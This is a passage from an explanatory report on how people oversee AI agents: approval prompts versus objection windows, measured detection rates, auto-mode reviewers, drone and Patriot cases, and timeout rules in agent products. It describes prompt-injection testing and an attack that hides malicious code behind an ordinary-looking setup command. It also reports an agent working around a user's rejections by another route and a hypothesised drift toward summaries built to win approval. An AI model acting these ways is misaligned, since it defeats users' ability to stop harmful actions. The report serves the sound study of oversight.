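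In this invented example, approval-first shows the programmer all 20 wrong actions, but the programmer will stop only those they recognise as wrong. If ten look like ordinary clean-up commands, the programmer may approve all ten. The detection rate is then 50 per cent, lower than the 60 per cent that default-to-proceed would achieve if the programmer recognised all 12 wrong actions among the suspicious notices. Neither design is always safer, because people may not look at the wrong actions under default-to-proceed and may not recognise them under approval-first.

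The two failures need different remedies. A system that proceeds by default has to draw the person's attention to the few actions that deserve it, while one that waits for approval has to show what an action will do, including effects the person did not ask for.

### From simulators to AI agents

These experiments probably made errors easier to catch than they are in everyday work with an agent. Each of the eight descents contained a conflict, and each drone session contained two or three cancelled targets. A programmer who has seen 499 correct deletions in a row has less reason to examine the next one. The participants also sat in front of their screens for the whole session with nothing else to do, and a sound announced each order to spare a target.

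Other differences favour the programmer. The drone simulation ran at about four times real speed, but a programmer whose agent is waiting for approval can usually take as long as they need, open the files and ask the agent to explain. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan also warned that their operators were not experts and that more training could change the results considerably. The pilots' difficulties came partly from poor cockpit feedback, but a coding agent can show the exact lines it plans to change.

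Because these differences work in opposite directions, the 13 per cent of wrong strikes can't be used to estimate how many harmful commands a programmer would let through, which has to be measured directly in studies of people using AI agents. The causes of the errors apply to programmers better than the numbers do, since a programmer can also overlook an action that does more than expected. The drone experiment is most relevant to someone watching several agents with short countdowns. It has little relevance to a programmer who starts an agent and goes to lunch, because that person can't object before the countdown ends, however good the notice is.

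## How often users of AI agents stop a harmful action

In a test with 1,053 people, participants stopped about one in seven harmful commands when a coding agent asked for their approval. No comparable figure seems to exist for agents that proceed unless someone objects.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

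The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, the figure used in the earlier cost example. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
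| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column shows how much a person would add as a backup. Testers refused six, or about 5 per cent, of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the reviewer. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the reviewer alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. A drop of that size can reverse the result of the earlier cost example. For a deletion that nobody can undo, asking is 70 cents cheaper than proceeding if people catch 17 per cent of errors, and 50 cents dearer if they catch 5 per cent. (Both figures keep the invented 5 per cent for default-to-proceed, which might also fall over a long session.)

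Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who clicked quickly, they would have done worse than the others even when fresh.

### Differences between the test and real work

The true rate in everyday work could be higher or lower than 13.6 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to read the command closely, and a programmer with real files at stake might catch more. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, which made the task easier. An ordinary-looking clean-up command that follows a link into another folder would be harder to recognise.

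Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer blocks harmless commands, and a useless reviewer that blocked every command would score 100 per cent on this test. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's auto mode, sees at least one denial in about 10 per cent of sessions, but this figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

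For someone choosing between approval-first and default-to-proceed, the experiment's main limitation is that no tester had a veto. The experiment compared a classifier with a person who had to answer, so it shows how many wrong actions people stop when asked, but not how many they would stop if actions went ahead unless they objected.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

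Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, the share was 2.4 per cent. The gap appeared at every level, so it doesn't result from choosing 7 as the cut-off.

These are shares of flagged sessions, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. At the same percentages, 63 sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode would be seriously harmful. If the systems had flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, the counts would be 63 and 24.

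Users also chose their own mode. People who work on production systems may prefer to approve each command, and their mistakes do more damage in any mode. The grading model could have made errors too. The comparison measures harm in real projects, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

### Outside tests and Simon Willison's reservations

Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the reviewer. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against a first set of attacks, Apollo tested it again on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted, so 7 per cent isn't the miss rate in ordinary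 use.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even without auto mode's reviewer, so the test shows little about the reviewer's effect. The effect was clearer in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change that result.

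None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent if the attempts were independent. If the ten runs of each scenario mostly repeat one another, there are effectively only 72 tests, and the upper limit rises to about 4 per cent.

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, responded to these results in August 2026. He agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it. The 90.3 per cent figure for the Codex reviewer, described earlier, also comes from its maker, OpenAI.

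Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to use a second package to fetch some model files before running the tests. The second package is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Neither the reviewer nor a person would see the malicious code by reading the command, which looks like ordinary preparation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the possible loss without relying on anyone to recognise the attack.

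### Code that passes its checks but is wrong

Besides running harmful commands, an agent can write code that runs but does the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent edited the file directly, so participants could object only afterwards, by correcting the code.

The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and in another two it had a visible defect that the checks caught, with a comment exposing the problem. The code had to pass the checks before participants could move on, but the instructions warned them that passing did not prove the code correct.

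Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 per cent). They readily noticed the visible defects, but the rules gave them little choice because they could not hand in failing code. For 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79 per cent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking users how sure they are would not identify the approvals that need a second look.

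Most people did check. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the automatic checks, but the checking often missed the point:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such targeted checking. Participants most often failed to catch a defect because they never saw evidence of it; they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. For example, the code in a billing task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example didn't reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. A system that listed untested requirements would help more here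 than one that only asked users to look again.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They spent part of the extra time repairing the defect. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task without typing, so a user who is not typing may be reading carefully. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

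A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The 39 per cent can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 13.6 per cent, since finding a flaw in code and refusing a dangerous command are different jobs. Success varied from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than most agents would give them.

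### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

The study that came closest to testing agents that proceed unless a person objects was about web browsing. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 dark patterns in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others.

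Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work. Doing nothing and letting the video run counted as approval of the agent's actions, while skipping the task counted as disagreement.

On an unweighted average across the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising an agent. For settings that were harmful by default, avoidance rose from 33 to 80 per cent. Tang and colleagues write that avoidance improved in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their published rates it improved in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. Each rate is based on about 11 people, so one person's choice changes it by about nine percentage points.

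The improvement doesn't measure how well people supervise. It is partly due to the agent, Operator, which Tang and colleagues chose because it had avoided more dark patterns than any other agent they tried. Participants also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them even when they hadn't noticed the manipulation, but left the task unfinished.

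Supervision also narrowed people's attention to the path the agent had taken. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of tasks they did alone. One participant said that after the agent clicked on a product, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

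Participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, as it did before placing an order. At other times they tended to let Operator continue. Requests for approval may therefore make people pay closer attention. But Operator asked at obviously important moments, when people might have looked more closely anyway.

### The missing comparison between approval and a veto

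To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an agent that asks first or one that proceeds unless they object, then plant the same errors in both. No such experiment with language-model agents seems to have been published. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a comparison of four approval screens in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, but every screen required them to approve or deny. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 113 people that compared approval of each action, automated review and rules written in advance.

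Such an experiment would need about 600 people in each group, each seeing one planted error, to distinguish a detection rate of 13.6 per cent from one of 8.6 per cent with reasonable confidence. That difference matters because, in the earlier example without undo, asking is worth 50 cents of the user's attention only if it raises the detection rate by more than five percentage points. A small company that tests both designs on 20 employees won't learn which one helps users catch more errors unless the difference is very large.

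### What developers report about their own checking

Surveys can show where people direct their attention, but not what share of errors they catch, because people don't know which errors they missed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions.

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing code and reviewing actions are largely separate habits. A developer may read every changed line and still approve, without close review, a command that deletes a folder, because the deletion may never appear in the code.

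Thirty-six per cent of developers often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review, the highest share for any type of action. Twenty-one per cent did the same for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

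Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first, and some developers may have learned about incidents by causing them. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be sensible, so these approvals weren't necessarily mistakes.

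Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful review defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

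About 77 per cent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it depends on dangerous requests looking unusual. The Anthropic testers approved most of the commands they saw that were meant to be clearly dangerous, so how careful people say they are is weak evidence of what they will catch.

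A refusal may also achieve less than the person intends. One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are rejecting a single action or a whole approach. Without that distinction, a log can record a successful override even though the agent goes on to cause the same harm by other means.

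### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer." When an agent takes over the work through which people learned to recognise errors, they practise less, lose track of what the system is doing, and come to rely on shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. When a rare failure occurs, they are less able to deal with it than before they had the agent. The argument extends an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

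Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make careless approvals more common. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work, a tired user's careless "yes" rewards the agent. Over time, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which makes users even less likely to review them carefully. The researchers present this loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

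The evidence for the wider argument is uneven. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, but that was fatigue, which a night's sleep might have relieved, whereas lost skill would take months to show. In the Python study, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice at oversight can evidently help when people learn what they missed, but ordinary approval prompts don't provide that feedback.

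In the same study, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, although one group had only seven people and the other six. So if long use of agents erodes programming skill, users will probably catch fewer defects. Yet people with more experience of agents did no worse than the rest, and the study didn't follow anyone for long enough to observe a decline.

One reply is that automated review can take over routine checks, so it matters less if people are bad at them. Anthropic's test supports this for clearly dangerous commands, where the automated reviewer caught far more than people did and was not subject to fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. Their proposals include automating checks that need no judgement, which would leave people more attention for decisions that do.

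But a good reviewer leaves people to catch the rarest and least obvious errors, which is the situation Bainbridge described. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, which suggests that people are a poor second check against the same kind of danger. They may be more useful for judging whether the agent is doing what they wanted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. Similarly, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts.

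People can judge a plan only while they still understand the work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI, take enforced breaks, and sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's. These measures take time, and users may not welcome them, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to discourage over-reliance.

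## Choosing the notice and the length of the objection window

When an agent proceeds by default, its designer needs to know how often people will object in time. Without a measured rate for AI agents, the designer has to estimate it from its parts.

### The chance of a timely objection

To stop a wrong action, a person has to be present, see the notice, recognise the error, decide to object, and act before the window closes. The detection rate is the product of five probabilities, each covering only people who got through the earlier steps:

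detection rate = P(present) × P(sees notice) × P(recognises error) × P(decides to object) × P(acts in time)

Suppose a programmer is at the screen 40 per cent of the time and recognises half of the agent's errors. For simplicity, assume that a programmer at the screen always sees the notice and objects to every error they recognise. Their reaction times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 45 seconds, so the chance that they react within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/45), which is 74 per cent for 60 seconds. A 60-second window therefore stops 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.74, or about 15 per cent, of wrong actions.

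A programmer at the screen almost always reacts within a ten-minute window, which raises the rate to 20 per cent. The longer window also gives absent programmers time to come back. If 30 per cent return in time to review the notice, they stop another 9 per cent (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50), for a total of 29 per cent. The return rates in the table are invented.

| Window | Present and reacts in time | Absent but returns in time | Share of wrong actions stopped |
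|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 49% | 0% | 10% |
| 60 seconds | 74% | 0% | 15% |
| 10 minutes | Nearly 100% | 30% | 29% |
| 8 hours | Nearly 100% | 90% | 47% |

Of the people at the screen, 93 per cent react within about two minutes, so a longer window makes little difference for them. Even if the window never closed and everyone came back to the screen, people could stop at most half of the errors, because they don't recognise the rest.

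Other changes can therefore achieve more than a longer window. If a clearer notice raised recognition from 50 to 75 per cent, a 60-second window would stop 22 per cent of wrong actions. If the clock started only when the programmer opened the notice, the same window would stop 37 per cent, more than a ten-minute window that starts immediately. The agent would then have to wait whenever the programmer was away.

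The exponential distribution overstates how well very short windows work, because it assumes that some people react almost instantly. Hard errors also take longer to find. In the Python study described earlier, finding and fixing a silent defect took minutes. If finding such defects took five minutes on average, a 60-second window would stop less than 4 per cent of them. A designer should therefore measure how long people take to recognise realistic errors, rather than how quickly they can click "stop".

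### Patriot's veto and the 2003 shootings

Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, shows what can happen when operators are present but can't recognise an error. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the Army took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A ballistic missile attack leaves too little time for a person to handle each step, so it is easier to justify letting the system act unless a person objects. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where it is more likely to misidentify a target.

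During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these were two of 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent.

That share is high partly because there were few real targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, so the two shootings amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. A system can therefore make very few mistakes per flight and still be wrong in a substantial share of the cases that reach an operator.

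The operators also had little evidence to help them spot a mistake. The Defense Science Board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that Patriot batteries had weak connections to other air-defence systems. Hawley adds that the Army had taught crews to trust Patriot "without question". A longer window would have helped only if operators could have used it to get better information.

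After the Tornado incident, commanders added a pause by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile found the F-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

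The order described the state of the launchers, but carrying it out fired a missile. The director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A warning could have corrected either mistake by stating that returning a launcher to ready would immediately fire at the track. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

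After the second shooting, the Air Force required that it authorise each Patriot shot individually. This protected friendly aircraft but, in Hawley's view, effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, supported by changes to displays, software and training. Hawley doubts that control alone is enough. He describes an automated system with an inadequately trained crew as fully automated in practice, even when someone is at the controls. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that giving an AI agent a takeover button doesn't prove that a person has effective control.

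### How UN Regulation 171 checks that drivers can object

UN Regulation 171, which applies a veto to driving, covers systems that continuously help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published the version in force since September 2025 as *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025).

The regulation allows some manoeuvres, such as lane changes, under an approval-first rule, in which the system proposes the manoeuvre and may begin only after the driver confirms it. For a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system only has to give notice early enough for the driver to react. The general rule sets no fixed number of seconds, but the manufacturer must account for the driver's likely reaction time in each situation and ensure that the driver can safely intervene at any point, including halfway through a lane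 change.

When the car isn't asking the driver to keep their hands on the wheel, the regulation requires the manufacturer to assume that the driver needs at least one second to respond to an urgent alert and grasp the wheel, unless the manufacturer can show another way to keep the car controllable. One second is the shortest estimate allowed, so a designer shouldn't treat it as a recommended objection window.

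Drivers can override the system with the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission controls, so they don't have to find a special veto button. The system may not begin a manoeuvre if it detects a collision risk on the planned path, if it detects that the driver has disengaged, or if it is already warning the driver about disengagement. It checks attention by monitoring the driver's hands, gaze or both. If the driver doesn't respond to warnings and take the necessary control, the car brakes to a stop.

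The earlier calculation treated the programmer's presence as a matter of chance, but the driving rule makes signs of attention a condition for starting. A coding agent could start its countdown only while the programmer was active at the screen, but activity doesn't prove attention. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring can't directly detect cognitive disengagement, such as when a driver looks at the road while thinking about something else. Keyboard activity would be even weaker evidence, since the programmer might be typing in another window.

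Under the stricter original rules, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the system monitored their gaze and triggered alarms after 5 seconds, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) proposed allowing system-initiated manoeuvres and letting systems skip hands-on requests. Writing for the European Transport Safety Council in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Frank Mütze argued that regulators should prohibit both until scientists agree that they are safe. He objected that drivers would remain responsible for manoeuvres they had not made.

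UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) later proposed allowing system-initiated manoeuvres beyond highways and while the system is not asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. It also proposed better driver monitoring. Norway welcomed the monitoring but worried that the assistance would become too close to automated driving. China asked for evidence that the earlier rules were safe enough. The head of the task force replied that the amendments were meant to add new uses, not to correct safety deficiencies, which left China's question unanswered.

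UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records the adoption of those amendments. An adopted UN vehicle rule enters into force unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). Those six months had not passed by early October 2026, so the 2025 version still applied.

### What a notice should contain

A useful notice describes the effect of an action, what nobody can undo, the deadline and how to object. For the earlier clean-up command that also follows a link to a folder of datasets, such a notice might read:

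> At 14:32, this command will permanently delete 400 build files and 12 dataset files. The datasets have no backup. Press Esc to stop everything, or untick the datasets to keep them.

The 12 dataset files are the most important part of this notice, because the programmer expected to lose only build files. Where possible, ordinary code should list the affected files by simulating the command, because an agent that has overlooked the link will also leave the datasets out of its description.

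Stating in the notice which losses can't be undone draws the programmer's attention to them. The deadline for objecting should be the last moment when the system can reliably cancel the action. A clock time is clearer than "in 30 seconds", since the programmer may not read the notice immediately.

The way to object should be obvious, but the system should also recognise objections that people make by other means. The drone operators, for example, often cancelled a strike by changing the drone's plan instead of using the veto box. Regulation 171 also accepts the controls a driver already uses. Removing the datasets from the agent's task list should stop the agent from deleting them, even if the programmer never presses Esc.

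These recommendations are based on accidents, simulator studies and reasoning about the task, so a designer should test a notice on planted errors before relying on it.

### When several notices arrive together

When notices overlap, the programmer has less time for each one. Suppose three notices with 60-second windows appear at once, and the programmer deals with them one at a time, taking 45 seconds on average for each. The chance of finishing in time is 74 per cent for the first notice, 38 per cent for the second and 15 per cent for the third. The average falls to 42 per cent, even though each notice still displays a full minute.

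The system can avoid this by starting each clock only after the programmer has dealt with the previous notice. It can also group actions that need only one judgement. One notice about deleting 400 similar build files is easier to handle than 400 separate notices. But the 12 datasets need their own line and their own option to object, so that the programmer notices them and can keep them without blocking the useful deletions.

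Timing also depends on what the programmer is doing. An interruption disrupts more when someone is concentrating, as with LookOut, the meeting scheduler described earlier. If the actions aren't urgent, an agent could save notices for a natural break, provided that no action's objection window starts before its notice is delivered.

### The costs of a longer window

When most actions are correct, a longer window can add a lot of waiting and prevent few errors. The agent in the earlier example takes 1,000 actions a month, 20 of them wrong. With 60-second windows, it waits about 17 hours a month, and the programmer stops about three wrong actions. With ten-minute windows, it waits about 167 hours, and the programmer stops about six. The extra 150 hours prevent only about three more errors. The delay matters less if the agent can do other work while it waits, but many steps depend on the result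 of the one before.

Longer windows work better on a small, risky group of actions. Suppose a rule could pick out 50 actions that included 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Ten-minute windows on those 50 would take about eight hours and stop about four errors, so they would take less time and stop more errors than one-minute windows on every action. The other five wrong actions would proceed without a window, so the rule would have to leave out only actions whose effects people could tolerate or reverse.

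A longer window also gives the situation more time to change. Chen and colleagues warn that even a short delay between checking and acting can cause an error, because on-screen windows and other software may change in the meantime. The programmer might review a list of 400 old build files at noon, then save a new file in the same folder at 12:05. If the agent deletes the whole folder at 12:10, it destroys a file that was not in the notice.

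Regulation 171 addresses the same problem in driver-confirmed manoeuvres. Even after the driver confirms a lane change, the system must aim not to begin unless the target lane is clear and the reason for the change still exists. A coding agent should likewise compare the folder with the notice just before deleting anything. It could then delete only the listed files that haven't changed and issue a new notice for the rest.

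## Deciding what silence means

An objection window that closes without an answer shows only that nobody objected. The programmer may have read the notice and agreed with it, but they may also have been at lunch, missed the notice behind another application, misunderstood it, or assumed that a colleague would deal with it. A designer therefore needs to know how much evidence silence gives that the action is right.

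### How much silence lowers the chance of an error

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the answer. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of good actions that people object to by mistake. After silence, the chance that the action is wrong is:

p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

Suppose that 2 per cent of actions are wrong, and that people object to 1 per cent of good actions and stop 15 per cent of wrong ones, as in the earlier estimate for a 60-second window. Out of 1,000 actions, 20 are wrong. People stop three of these and about ten good ones, which leaves 17 wrong actions among 987. When nobody objects, then, the chance that an action is wrong falls only from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent. If people stopped 90 per cent of wrong actions, two would remain among 972, or 0.2 per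 cent.

| Chance that the action is wrong | People stop 15% of wrong actions | People stop 90% of wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 2% | 2% |
| After silence | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| After an objection | 23% | 65% |

Even when people check poorly, an objection is strong evidence of an error. If they detect 15 per cent of errors, an objection makes it more than ten times as likely that the action was wrong, while silence lowers that chance by only about a seventh. An agent that receives an objection should therefore recheck similar actions, but it shouldn't treat a lack of objections as a reason to take more risks.

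The 15 per cent is an average over people who were at the screen and people who were not. If the programmer was away, silence provides no information, and the chance of an error stays at 2 per cent. If the programmer opened the notice, had plenty of time and recognises half of all errors, silence lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. Recording whether anyone opened the notice makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

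Sending the notice to more people may not help, because each may leave the objection to someone else. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. If five people each had a 31 per cent chance of responding independently, the chance that at least one would respond would be 84 per cent, about the same as for a single student who believed no one else was listening. Overlooking a notice differs from ignoring an emergency, but a notice to a team channel should still name the person expected to check it.

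### Timeout rules in current products

Products differ in how long they wait for a response and in what they do if no one responds. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes the rules for its platform, on which companies run agents in settings such as factories. Agno's *Confirmation Timeout Example*, Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* are worked examples from companies that provide software for building agents. The table compares these four products with three coding agents.

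| Product and request | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, question about the task | Optional interval; users report 60 seconds | The program may choose an answer |
| Claude Code, question about the task | No limit by default | The agent waits |
| Cursor, question about the task | No limit since version 3.10 | The agent waits |
| Cursor, change of working mode | 15 seconds | The request expires and may count as a rejection |
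| HiveMQ, action sent for review | 5 minutes by default | The action runs by default |
| Agno, step that needs confirmation | Set by the developer | Approve, skip or cancel, as the developer chose |
| Temporal, risky action | 5 minutes in the example | The action does not run |
| Cloudflare, expense approval | 7 days in the example | The workflow reports a timeout and stops |

HiveMQ's rule comes closest to treating silence as agreement. After the timeout, the agent runs the action "as if a person approved it." This applies only to actions that someone has set up for review, since a new agent runs everything immediately. For actions such as stopping a production line, HiveMQ recommends a stricter "controlled" setting and states that an unanswered action in this setting doesn't run. But the general fallback, for any setting without its own rule, is to continue. A designer should therefore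 set "reject" explicitly for controlled actions, as HiveMQ also advises.

A notice's wording can also make silence misleading. In one of HiveMQ's sample notices, the agent begins "I adjusted the threshold" and asks whether this was appropriate, although it is still waiting to make the change. A factory operator who thinks the change has already happened has less reason to respond quickly.

Agno lets the developer choose what happens when nobody responds. Its example asks for confirmation before deleting 1,247 old records, and skips the deletion if nobody responds within ten seconds. The program checks the deadline only when something resumes the workflow. If the developer had chosen "approve", the deletion might therefore run hours after the deadline, by which time the records or the reasons for deleting them might have changed.

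In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, Mercer (2026) explains that Codex's agent can attach a time limit to a question, after which the program may answer it. The limit applies to questions about how to do the task, while requests to run a command go through a separate approval process. Users who wanted to answer for themselves asked OpenAI for a setting to turn off the automatic answers, and their request was still open on 31 July 2026. Mercer suggests instructing the agent not to set a limit, or installing a script that removes the limit before the question appears. The script is more dependable because the agent may ignore the instruction.

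Claude Code briefly had a similar timer. According to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), a version Anthropic released on 1 July made the agent continue after 60 seconds without an answer. A countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered part of a question and stepped away, the program submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest. Anthropic had not listed the change in its release notes, and a complaint about it on GitHub drew 384 thumbs-up reactions.

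Users can miss such a deadline even when they are present. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* describes three times when Claude Code went ahead without an answer while the writer was at the screen comparing the options.

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made the change, apologised and said that it should have been optional. He had added the timer because questions were unexpectedly stopping long jobs. Another user described this problem, returning after what should have been hours of work to find that Claude had asked a question near the start. Thariq also said he had not intended these questions as a safety check, though some users had come to rely on them as one. The timer did not apply to requests for permission to use tools. But a user who had already allowed the agent to deploy software without asking would see no such request, so the question "staging or production?" might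 be their last chance to object.

Anthropic turned the timer off by default about two days after the complaint. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) lists the remaining choices as 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or never. Users can set the timer only for themselves, so a shared project file can't impose it on a team.

### Reporting silence to the agent

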